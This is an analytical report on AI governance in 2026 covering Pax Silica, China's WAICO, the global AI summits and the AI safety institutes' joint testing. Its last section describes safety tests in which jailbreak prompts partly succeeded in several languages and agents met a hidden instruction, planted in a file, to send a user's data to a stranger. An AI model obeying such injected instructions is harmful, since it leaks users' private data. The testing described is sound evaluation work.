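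The department offered up to $50 million for the pilot and its possible extension to other countries. It opened the competition on 12 August and closed it on 20 August. Eight days is very little time to design an international customs system, which suggests that officials either were in a hurry or already knew who would apply. The public listing showed total funding of $0, which Bureaucracy Times treats as a discrepancy to clear up, not as proof that the money was missing. By 17 November it had found no record of an award, although one may exist that the records don't show.

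The Philippines offered Pax Silica a 4,000-acre industrial zone at New Clark City, north of Manila, for chip and electronics manufacturing. In May 2026 Joshua Bingcang, who heads the government agency that owns the land, said the United States had asked for the zone to operate under American law and for its personnel to have diplomatic immunity, and that the Philippines had refused. Helberg denied seeking immunity and said Washington wanted legal certainty for investors. Farmers' groups oppose the loss of land, and other campaigners fear that the country will export nickel and cobalt while the skilled work stays abroad. Poorer countries that supply minerals get a more secure buyer by joining Pax Silica, but the coalition's declaration does not promise them factories.

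The usual criticism of Pax Silica, that it has no roadmap, is fair on this record. The Senate committee that oversees the State Department's budget seems to agree, because its explanatory statement for the 2027 financial year calls for a strategy that covers the initiative. The administration's best reply is the San Francisco working groups, which give the coalition subjects to work on but still no deadlines or budget. Pax Silica is also only a year old, and mines and chip plants take many years to build. These are good reasons to be patient about construction, but weaker excuses for not having published a plan.

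Chinese state media make the opposite criticism, that it is too effective at excluding outsiders. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) called the ten signatories "an exclusive small circle" and argued that shutting China out would raise costs and lose Western companies their markets. It is probably right about costs, since duplicating a working supply chain is expensive. American officials would say that the expense is insurance, and China's licensing rules of October 2025 support that argument. Beijing also accepts a similar expense when it keeps Nvidia's chips out to protect its own chip industry.

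### The American AI Exports Program

Pax Silica secures inputs, while the American AI Exports Program is supposed to sell the complete packages of chips, models and software that the July 2025 action plan promised. The two overlap in the June statement, in which 35 governments agreed to look at exporting such packages jointly. Joint exports are attractive to Japan and South Korea because their companies could supply part of a package that American diplomats help to sell.

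Foreign buyers can still see few results from the programme. No priority package had been publicly named by late August 2026, so no deal under the programme could be attributed to a particular group of companies. Meanwhile, American AI companies have sold plenty abroad by other routes. The best-known foreign project, the Stargate data centre complex that OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced for Abu Dhabi in May 2025, predates the programme.

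The Emirates also show that helping Washington in a war tends to do more than Pax Silica membership to bring a country American chips. The National (2026) quotes Helberg at the June summit praising the "courage" the Emirates had shown "throughout this incredibly trying time", a reference to the war with Iran. Around the time of the Shanghai signing in July, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that Washington had relaxed its chip curbs for the country after its support in that conflict. Abu Dhabi had already been a member of Pax Silica for about half a year when this reward came.

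Being a founding member of Pax Silica did not exempt Singapore from US chip controls. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, and the next day the Commerce Department named it among the five countries to which exports of advanced chips now need a licence.

This ought to worry the people promoting the programme, which appeals to friendly governments by promising that they can buy American systems and rely on them. A government that looked at Singapore would conclude that its access depends on how Washington judges its ports and its Chinese customers at the time. It might still buy American chips, since they are better than the alternatives. But it would also have a reason to stay on good terms with China, and WAICO makes that easy.

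### What China has founded

China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, and representatives of 28 other countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, attended, but WAICO is outside the United Nations system. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

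Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania signed on 31 July, according to the state broadcaster's report *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (CCTV News, 2026). These eight brought the total to 37, and by November the foreign ministry was referring to 38 founding members.

The agreement covers the organisation's purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision-making procedure and membership, according to the summary in CCTV News' *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026). The summary doesn't give a voting rule, a budget or the number of ratifications needed for the agreement to enter into force. It gives more detail on the planned work, which has three parts.

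WAICO's priority is to build up its members' abilities through training, joint research, technical cooperation and policy exchanges. It is also meant to connect countries that want AI for particular industries with those that can provide it, and to encourage shared open-source development. It is also meant to support the United Nations in AI governance and help carry out the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital technology.

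The matchmaking is the part most likely to matter commercially. Of the founders whose names are public, only China has companies that sell leading AI models and the cloud services to run them, so the "supply" will mostly be Chinese. WAICO could end up helping Alibaba and Huawei sell abroad, as the exports programme is meant to help their American competitors. It could still be a reasonable deal for the buyers, since many of them have no realistic prospect of an American package.

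WAICO requires little of its members in return. CCTV News says joining does not affect a country's cooperation with third parties and will not unnecessarily constrain how it develops AI. So members can buy from anyone, and WAICO does not bind any of them, including China, to safety rules.

As of early December, WAICO had not started work. A founder is bound only once it ratifies the agreement. The Standing Committee of China's legislature approved ratification in early November. On 9 November the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said China was the first founder to ratify and presented this as proof of commitment, according to *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026), from the Shanghai business news outlet Yicai. His statement also means that no other founder had ratified in the nearly four months after the ceremony, which is quite normal for a treaty but leaves WAICO with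 no conduct for outsiders to judge.

### How one study placed WAICO on the map

Guey and colleagues, whose study of fifteen bodies and instruments dates from June 2026, a month before the signing, gave each founding text a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for how strongly it emphasised a principle. Five of the principles go into an index of orientation:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

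WAICO scored +2.0, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics +1.0, and the UN's panel and dialogue 0.0. The Council of Europe's AI convention and the G7's Hiroshima Process both scored −1.5, and the EU AI Act scored lowest, at −2.0.

The index runs from −2 to +3, because three principles raise the score and only two lower it, so its midpoint is not zero. A text that gave full weight to all five principles would score +1. UNESCO's text has that score, so it may favour sovereignty no more than rights. The texts' order on the scale is therefore more informative than their distance from zero. The EU's law scores −2, the lowest possible, and WAICO scores +2, one point below the highest.

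A 2025 statement on AI from the leaders of BRICS, the group of large emerging economies, matched WAICO's score of +2.0. The two differed on a second measure, breadth of membership, which runs from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a body open to all. WAICO scored 1.00 and the BRICS statement 0.40. The only other case that combined open membership with a score above UNESCO's on the first measure was China's 2023 initiative, which WAICO grew out of. Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO fills a gap, since no existing organisation combines open membership with an agenda that puts development first.

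They consider the objection that the place looks empty only because they left out bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union, which has nearly universal membership and works on the digital divide. They answer that the ITU is a technical agency within the UN, not a general body for AI governance. That is true, but it narrows the finding, because many institutions help poor countries with technology and WAICO is new mainly in combining AI, sovereignty and open membership.

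The gap it names does exist. None of the eight Western-led cases gave development a high score, while six of the other seven did.

A third measure counts how many of five working parts a body has: a published charter, permanent staff, its own funds, a procedure for decisions and a settled list of members. WAICO tied for last with 1 out of 5, while the EU AI Act scored 5. The July agreement should raise WAICO's score because it covers structure, decisions and membership. Pax Silica, which the study did not include, would score about 2. It has a public declaration and a list of signatories, but the State Department stands in for a secretariat, its fund is only planned and it has no voting rules.

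Five researchers, four of them at Tsinghua, assigned the scores using their own judgement, and nobody has yet tested whether other readers would give the same ones. Guey and colleagues also scored WAICO on its promises but several of its competitors on negotiated law, which is nearly always narrower. They acknowledge both problems and make three predictions that could be checked against WAICO's membership: it would attract mainly developing countries, impose no political condition, and have few members that belong to the Global Partnership on AI, a body founded in 2020 mostly by advanced democracies.

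The first two hold so far. Founders such as Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Iran and Sudan could hardly have passed a test of democratic values. The third holds with exceptions, since Brazil and Serbia belong to both coalitions. The breadth score of 1.00 reflected open eligibility, and the 38 members are about a fifth of the countries that could join.

### Who joined which

| | Pax Silica | WAICO founders include |
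|---|---|---|
| Asia and the Pacific | Australia, India, Japan, **Kazakhstan**, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea | Brunei, China, Indonesia, **Kazakhstan**, Laos, Pakistan, Vietnam |
| Middle East and Caucasus | Israel, Qatar, United Arab Emirates | Georgia, Iran |
| Europe | Britain, Finland, Germany, Greece, Italy, Norway, Portugal, Sweden, and the EU as a body | Belarus, Russia, Serbia |
| Americas | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama, Paraguay, United States | Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Venezuela |
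| Africa | None | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and ten others |

The WAICO column draws on the Chinese government's account of the ceremony, CCTV News, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*.

Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 26 June and the WAICO agreement twenty days later. It has long borders with both Russia and China and sells minerals that the American coalition wants, so it had good reasons to sign both. Singapore may also belong to both coalitions. Some lists include it among WAICO's founders, but it is not one of the eight that signed at the end of July.

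No African country has signed Pax Silica, although the Democratic Republic of Congo mines most of the world's cobalt. At least thirteen African countries have signed up to WAICO. Canada is only an observer of Pax Silica, and France and Spain have not signed it individually but are covered by the EU's signature. WAICO lacks India, the Gulf states that are spending most heavily on AI, and every rich democracy, unless Singapore counts as one. It is also closed to Taiwan, because Beijing does not accept Taiwan as a sovereign state.

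Older groupings have split between the two coalitions. Among the BRICS countries, Brazil, Russia, Indonesia and Iran joined China in WAICO, while India and the Emirates are in the American inner circle. Their leaders had all endorsed the same BRICS statement on AI in 2025, the one that scored +2.0. In South-East Asia, Indonesia, Vietnam, Laos and Brunei joined WAICO, and the Philippines joined Pax Silica. The AI governance principles a government endorses are evidently a poor guide to whose supply chain it joins.

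### Two lists are not yet two blocs

Countries seem to be sorting themselves into two blocs, though the numbers are small. Pax Silica has 25 of the UN's 193 member states and WAICO has 38. If joining one had no bearing on joining the other, about five countries (25 × 38 ÷ 193) would be in both, but only one or two are. Loyalty doesn't explain the whole pattern. Pax Silica recruits countries with technology, minerals or shipping routes, and WAICO appeals to those that need help, so the lists would differ even if the United States and China were on good terms.

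Most UN members have also signed neither coalition's text (about 130, or about 110 if the EU's signature counts for all its members). This does not fit well with a world split into two camps, though some of these countries may not have been asked to join yet.

The test for the two-bloc scenario was whether countries that buy one power's chips and models stop using the other's, and neither coalition's founding text requires this. Kazakhstan can belong to both because Pax Silica's declaration is not binding and WAICO leaves its members free to deal with outsiders. Joining both is easy only while the commitments stay weak, so Kazakhstan's double membership is evidence against hard blocs in 2026 but only slight evidence about 2030.

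Pax Silica is more likely than the World AI Cooperation Organization to make it harder to work with both sides. If the ten San Francisco signatories agree on a list of sensitive technologies, they will want to know that other members don't pass them on, and they will obviously worry about a member that has joint laboratories with China. Companies are already preparing for such questions. Middle East AI News reports that in February 2026 G42 announced an assurance framework designed for Pax Silica's compliance demands. The Silicon Highway would add to the pressure, since a shipper could lose its fast lane because of its partners, even if no government had banned anything.

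WAICO could create the same difficulty by accident. Its founders include Russia and Iran, and American law severely restricts exports to both. A joint laboratory that used American chips and admitted Iranian researchers would probably break that law. Kazakhstan, or Singapore if it is a member, would then have to keep its American hardware out of WAICO's projects or run those projects on Chinese chips. China does not yet make enough of those chips for itself.

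Sceptics of WAICO ask who will pay for it, who will decide and how a body open to every government could agree on meaningful rules. Some regard it as mostly a matter of appearances. China's ratification partly answers them, and in form a treaty is a stronger commitment than anything Pax Silica's members have made. But a treaty whose terms rule out constraining its members can be fully in force and change very little. Guey and colleagues think WAICO will most likely serve as "a caucus with an address", where developing countries settle a common position and take it to larger forums. A caucus could be useful to China without a big budget or strict rules, but its members would have to vote together at the United Nations, and the 38 members include Brazil and Vietnam, which do not usually take instructions from Beijing.

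## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

China is outside Pax Silica and the United States is outside WAICO, so they can't settle anything with each other in either coalition. Both governments have, however, taken part in the global AI summits. There have been four since November 2023, and both governments endorsed the declarations of the first, at Bletchley Park in England, and the fourth, in New Delhi. It is hard to find any change in how either treated the other as a result. The summits have had more effect on AI companies, several of which published safety plans to meet a deadline, and on scientists, who now write a regular report for governments.

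| Summit | Who endorsed the main declaration | United States | China | Main promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of frontier models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Cooperate on safety, innovation and inclusion |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and regional blocs | No | Yes | Widen access to AI and study its effects on jobs and the environment |
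| New Delhi, February 2026 | 89 countries and 2 organisations | Yes | Yes | Spread AI's benefits through voluntary initiatives |

### From safety to investment

Britain limited the Bletchley summit to about 100 people from some 30 countries. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the governments agreed to identify shared risks, study them together, base their national policies on what they learned and meet again in 2024. Getting China to sign was an achievement, since Washington had tightened its chip controls only two weeks earlier.

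On the second day a smaller group discussed how to test new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU, along with leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and several other companies, but neither China nor any Chinese company. From the beginning, then, China helped describe the danger, but a mostly Western group discussed who would test the models. Six months later the same ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul declaration, and governments also agreed to connect their new AI safety institutes.

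France then renamed the summit and expanded it. *France’s AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came to Paris, where President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism and announced more than €109 billion of investment. The signatories promised a platform and incubator for public-interest AI and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. They discussed AI's energy use but made no substantial commitments to reduce it.

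The summit left frontier risk mostly to side events. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, called it a "missed opportunity", and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign. Some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for an end to the summits and working through existing bodies instead.

### Why the United States and Britain did not sign in Paris

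China signed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain refused. The US government gave no official reasons, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS reports that it disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance's speech to the summit supports this account. He told the delegates that he was "here to talk about AI opportunity", rather than AI safety (CyberScoop, 2025). He also warned them that buying cheap technology from authoritarian states meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", according to the German broadcaster DW.

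Britain objected for almost the opposite reason. A government spokesperson, quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided harder questions about national security. Downing Street denied that it was following the Americans and pointed out that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found it hard to tell what the government disagreed with in the statement. UKAI, a trade body, welcomed the refusal partly because it preserved the chance to work closely with American partners.

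The British explanation looks weaker in hindsight because Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, even though that text proposes no system of global governance and does not address hard questions about national security. The government may have decided that such texts were harmless, but the obvious difference is that the United States also signed in New Delhi.

### What governments agreed in New Delhi

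India's summit, which began on 16 February 2026, was the first in the series held in the Global South and much larger than the others. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), written by participants, puts attendance at 300,000 and calls the summit "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) puts the accompanying investment boost at $200 billion.

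IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that 88 countries and organisations had endorsed the declaration by 21 February, and that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to 91 by 24 February. The fullest text, the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), lists the first 89 endorsers. They include every Bletchley signatory except Nigeria and Türkiye, and twelve African countries, compared with three at Bletchley. Russia and Ukraine both endorsed the declaration, as did Iran and Israel. It was easier for them to do so because the declaration required nothing of its endorsers.

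The declaration has seven themes, which India called chakras: skills, access for social empowerment, trustworthiness, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth. Each comes with at least one voluntary initiative. For example, the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, under AI resources, is meant to help countries obtain the basic means of building and running AI. The Global AI Impact Commons, under economic growth, is a place where governments could find and copy applications that have worked elsewhere.

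The endorsers only "take note" of most of these products, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging them without agreeing to act on them. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in about two pages. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) fairly describes the text as having no concrete commitments. The text counts as talk, the lowest of the five levels of coordination, although a country that uses the Commons might get some useful information from it.

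Officials settled the declaration's text more than a week before the leaders met, so neither the American nor the Chinese presence at the summit can have changed it. A revised draft that circulated in Brussels on 10 February, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is nearly identical to the final version, and its passage on security is the same word for word. A participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) thought there was almost no Chinese participation. The summit fell in the week of the Lunar New Year, which probably explains some of that.

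### Washington's terms

The American delegation came to sell AI technology. It was led by Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and included Jacob Helberg, the official in charge of Pax Silica. In his speech, published as *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He complained that forums such as the United Nations' Global Dialogue maintain an atmosphere of fear. He welcomed the summits' move from "safety" through "action" to "impact", but doubted that much had changed besides the names.

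What he offered instead was "AI sovereignty", by which he meant that a country should own and control good technology without trying to build all of it. American companies would supply the parts. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists the new programmes that would help:

- The Commerce Department would include a partner country's own leading AI companies in the American export packages.
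- The Treasury would start a fund at the World Bank for countries that struggle to adopt AI, and several American agencies would provide further finance.
- The Peace Corps, which sends American volunteers abroad, would place technical volunteers with buyers to help get the systems running.
- The government's standards agency would help industry develop standards for AI agents.

Kratsios's pitch was an improvement on the usual one. The administration had earlier talked of a full American package, but Brookings noted that Kratsios presented American technology as a way for "independent partners" to get what they wanted. Brookings had recommended that Washington adapt its exports to local needs. But Washington can still require licences for the chips, as it did for Singapore in November.

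The New Delhi text also suited Washington better than the Paris one. It doesn't use the words "inclusive" or "diversity", it treats the environment mainly as a matter of energy-efficient AI, and its endorsers promise to respect national sovereignty. Brookings suggests that the American endorsement might show some openness to voluntary cooperation. That is possible, but generous. Kratsios had just told the same governments not to join efforts that are "purely symbolic", a phrase that describes the declaration he endorsed very well. A simpler explanation is that signing required nothing of Washington and pleased a host it was courting. India joined Pax Silica that month.

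India's accession to a coalition meant to reduce dependence on China was the strongest commitment between governments made around the summit. The summit declaration did not address the chip controls, and the Commerce Department extended them nine months later.

### How the wording on frontier risk changed

At Bletchley, governments wrote that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and admitted that the models' capabilities were "not fully understood". The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "frontier", "risk" or "safety". The closest it comes to these subjects is a short passage on "secure and trusted AI".

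One sentence from Bletchley seems to have survived in altered form in New Delhi. At Bletchley, the governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In New Delhi they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The likeness may be accidental, since diplomats often reuse such phrases. Even so, the two sentences show how far the governments had moved in 27 months, while the models became far more capable.

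They also changed their position on who should act. In 2023 they gave frontier developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, to be met through testing and evaluation, and encouraged them to be open about how they measured dangerous capabilities. In 2026 they recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation".

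At Bletchley, governments agreed that the dangers of AI were urgent but set no shared rules for dealing with them. Their declaration left each government free to respond in its own way, and it repeatedly uses phrases such as "as appropriate". In the years that followed, they gave up their agreement about the danger. That agreement had mattered because a government that has declared a danger urgent is easier to criticise when it does nothing.

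### Weaker content, or an agenda that countries wanted

The hosts may have gained signatures by diluting the text. This would fit the trade-off between breadth and depth that Cihon and colleagues described, and the numbers partly support it. The text with the strongest language on danger had 29 signatories, while a text with no such language had 91. But Lawfare describes how the G7 also took up AI safety and then scaled it back in favour of prosperity. The G7 had no new members to please, so something besides the search for signatures must also have played a part.

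Brookings takes the kinder view that much of the world wanted to share in AI and feared being shut out by cost, regulation or systems built for others. Usage figures make this plausible. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A government with so few users has more to gain from affordable computing power than from discussing models that its companies can't build. India also gave such countries something to join other than a contest between the US and China. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute told NBC News, in *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, that India was the player most confidently rejecting that two-power dynamic.

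This explains why development came onto the agenda, but not why risk went off it. There was room for both. The Bletchley declaration has a passage on the digital divide, and China's 2025 action plan covers both development and safety in its thirteen points. The host was not hostile to the subject of risk either. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, wrote a foreword to the safety report that month that drew attention to model evaluations and dangerous capability thresholds, but the declaration he was about to present included neither.

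American preferences probably explain some of the New Delhi Declaration's omission of frontier risk, because Washington had shown in Paris that it would refuse a text it disliked, but they can't explain all of it. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) credits India with broadening an agenda that had been about frontier risks, but France had already turned the summit towards investment a year earlier, in a text that Washington then rejected. France and India wanted investment, most of the guests wanted access to the technology, and the Americans wanted no rules. No signatory seems to have insisted on a passage about frontier risk as a condition of endorsing the New Delhi text.

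### The companies' promises in Seoul

In May 2024 sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, setting out how it measured severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and at what threshold they would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model whose risks it could not keep below that threshold. These commitments went further than anything the governments had promised one another, at Seoul or at any other summit in the series.

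CSIS found that many of the companies had published their frameworks by the deadline, as promised, but none presented its framework at the Paris summit, where they talked about new products instead. The deadline does seem to have prompted slower companies to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, before they were asked to at Seoul, but Meta, Microsoft and Amazon released theirs in early February 2025, just before the deadline.

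Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated such frameworks during 2025. As a count of promises kept, this figure is slightly too high, because it includes revisions of older documents and counts companies whether or not they signed in Seoul. It also doesn't measure the quality of the frameworks. Each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them. Most of these practices remain voluntary, although Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of them into law, which would matter more than any summit pledge.

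The Chinese record is poor. The only Chinese company among the original sixteen, Zhipu (now called Z.ai), had not published a framework when the deadline passed. The omission matters because Z.ai makes GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that built working attacks on Firefox in Epoch AI's test. A framework with a threshold for cyberattacks would have obliged the company to say, before releasing the weights, what it would do about such a model.

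Some Chinese institutions do write such documents. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI issued the second version of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2026, according to the references in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). Neither had signed in Seoul, and a framework from a research laboratory does not bind Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek. But a Chinese company that wanted to keep the Seoul promise would have a domestic example to follow.

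The companies at the New Delhi summit made a different set of commitments rather than renewing the promise. The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, described in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026), concern data on how people use AI. Such data could help governments see which jobs and regions AI is reaching, but it won't show whether a model is safe to release.

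### The International AI Safety Report

The other lasting product of the series is a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which began at Bletchley. The British government told Parliament that the report would gather the latest research on what frontier models can do and what risks they pose. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. More than 100 experts contributed. The secretariat is split between Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal.

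Governments take part through an advisory panel, to which each can nominate an expert. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries did so, including China, as did the EU, the OECD and the United Nations. The countries were all those at Bletchley except the United States, plus Mexico and New Zealand. According to Bengio, the United States commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version, although its Commerce Department had signed the 2025 edition. Washington did not say whether it objected to the contents or was merely withdrawing from another international project. In the same month, it endorsed a declaration that never mentions risk, the report's main subject.

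The practical loss is smaller than it looks because the panel gives only technical feedback, the writers have full control of the text, and the report makes no policy recommendations. A nomination therefore does not commit a government to anything. Americans are still heavily involved in the report. Researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon helped write it, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the industry reviewers.

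China's government nominated an expert, two Tsinghua professors served as senior advisers and a researcher from Concordia AI belonged to the writing group, but no Chinese AI company reviewed the draft. American involvement was nearly the reverse, with companies contributing but not the government. The report is weaker without input from the companies that build China's frontier models, and an American official who finds it inconvenient can say that his government never backed it.

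Even so, the report is the best evidence that the summits have produced something above the level of talk. Scientists whom rival governments trust agreed on an account of the evidence and revised it a year later, which amounts to exchanging information, the second level. The second edition narrowed its scope to emerging risks at the frontier and left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly to avoid duplicating the work of the United Nations' new scientific panel. That panel has a wider membership and a similar task, so the report will have to stay more detailed or more candid to be worth the effort.

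### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit at the Palexpo exhibition centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and sets two priorities: using AI for prosperity and progress, and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The organisers' description thus includes safety again, alongside trustworthiness and responsibility. The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, to shape the programme and recruit participants. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society will be able to comment before the summit at a series of events called Road to Geneva.

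The choice of Gianotti is promising for anyone who wants the summit to return to science, because CERN has long brought together researchers from rival countries. But the Swiss announcement mentions only "potential initiatives and outcomes" and does not promise a declaration. Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, has said he wants developing countries to take part fully and governance to work in practice, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The Swiss government puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million francs and says sponsors will have no influence over the agenda or the political results.

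The 2027 Geneva summit will compete for attention with the United Nations' Global Dialogue in New York the same year (Global Network Initiative, *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026). The United Arab Emirates is due to host the next summit in 2028 (Digital Watch, *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*, 2026). Because the Emirates belong to Pax Silica's inner circle, the Swiss may have the better chance of bringing frontier risk back into a text that both the United States and China would sign.

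## The AI safety institutes and common testing

At the Bletchley summit in 2023, Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Ten governments now belong to a network of such institutes, which has run three joint tests and published its first common guidance. This is the closest governments have come to common tests of AI, the third of the five levels of coordination. China is not a member. It has its own counterpart to the institutes, and in July 2026 a Chinese institute invited the world to pool its testing outside the network.

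### What an institute does

The British institute started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 staff, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). It tests whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and studies how a developer could make a structured case that a model is safe. Canada, France and India chose a cheaper design, in which existing research centres share the work.

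Most institutes cannot block a model's release, and they depend on developers for early access. The American institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. But Tanner and colleagues point out that the executive order of June 2026 put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge of the government's new early-access scheme, with NIST, the institute's parent agency, only consulted. If the most revealing tests move to the security agencies, the institute will have less to share with foreign partners.

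### How a joint test works

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test in October and November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how they did it:

1. **They agreed on the tasks.** These were three public benchmarks: school mathematics problems, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text, and a knowledge test in fourteen languages, which only the Americans ran.
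2. **They chose one model.** Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is open-weight, so each institute could run it without the developer's help.
3. **They tested it separately.** Each team recorded its settings, such as how much randomness it allowed and how long an answer could be.
4. **They compared scores and looked for the causes of any differences.** The teams met every week and exchanged code and transcripts.

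| Institute | Mathematics (% correct) | Reading (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| Britain | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

On the mathematics problems, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples, and two used the same eight. Singapore's score was still more than six points below the American one. The transcripts showed that the teams set different length limits and extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways. Once they aligned these settings, the gap almost disappeared.

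The reading scores differed because the Americans told the model to reason step by step and spent time improving their instructions, while the others kept theirs basic. Neither approach was a mistake, but the American score shows what the model can do when someone puts effort into the instructions, while the British score shows what it does with little help. The American approach is more informative for dangerous abilities, since a determined attacker would also make that effort.

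This matters for any future agreement that relies on test scores. If a rule applied to every model that scored above 80 on the reading test, Llama would fall under it in Washington but not in London or Singapore. Those three governments are friendly and could all inspect the model, yet they would disagree about whether the rule applied. Rival governments in the same position could easily suspect each other of cheating.

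### What the later tests found

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the next exercise, which tested whether a model's safeguards work outside English. The results first appeared in June 2025. Singapore ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on about 700 prompts in each of ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules. Another model graded the answers, and people fluent in each language checked the grades.

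Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, though the results were within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. Attempts to trick the models succeeded most often. In Mandarin, Malay and several other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions anyway. In French, Japanese, Korean and Farsi, they avoided refusing outright, which would be impolite. A tester who searched only for a plain "no" would misjudge both kinds of answer.

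The third exercise tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. The network published it in July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a part led by Singapore on fraud and leaks of private information, which used simulated tools and 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks, the user made a harmless request, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's data to a stranger.

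One model behaved acceptably in 46% of cases on average and the other in 23%. These low rates partly reflect incompetence, because on some harmless tasks an agent that could not work its tools was also marked as failing. Such breakdowns occurred in around 30% of the harmless tasks in English. The grading was also unreliable. The two models that acted as judges disagreed with human graders in 15 to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

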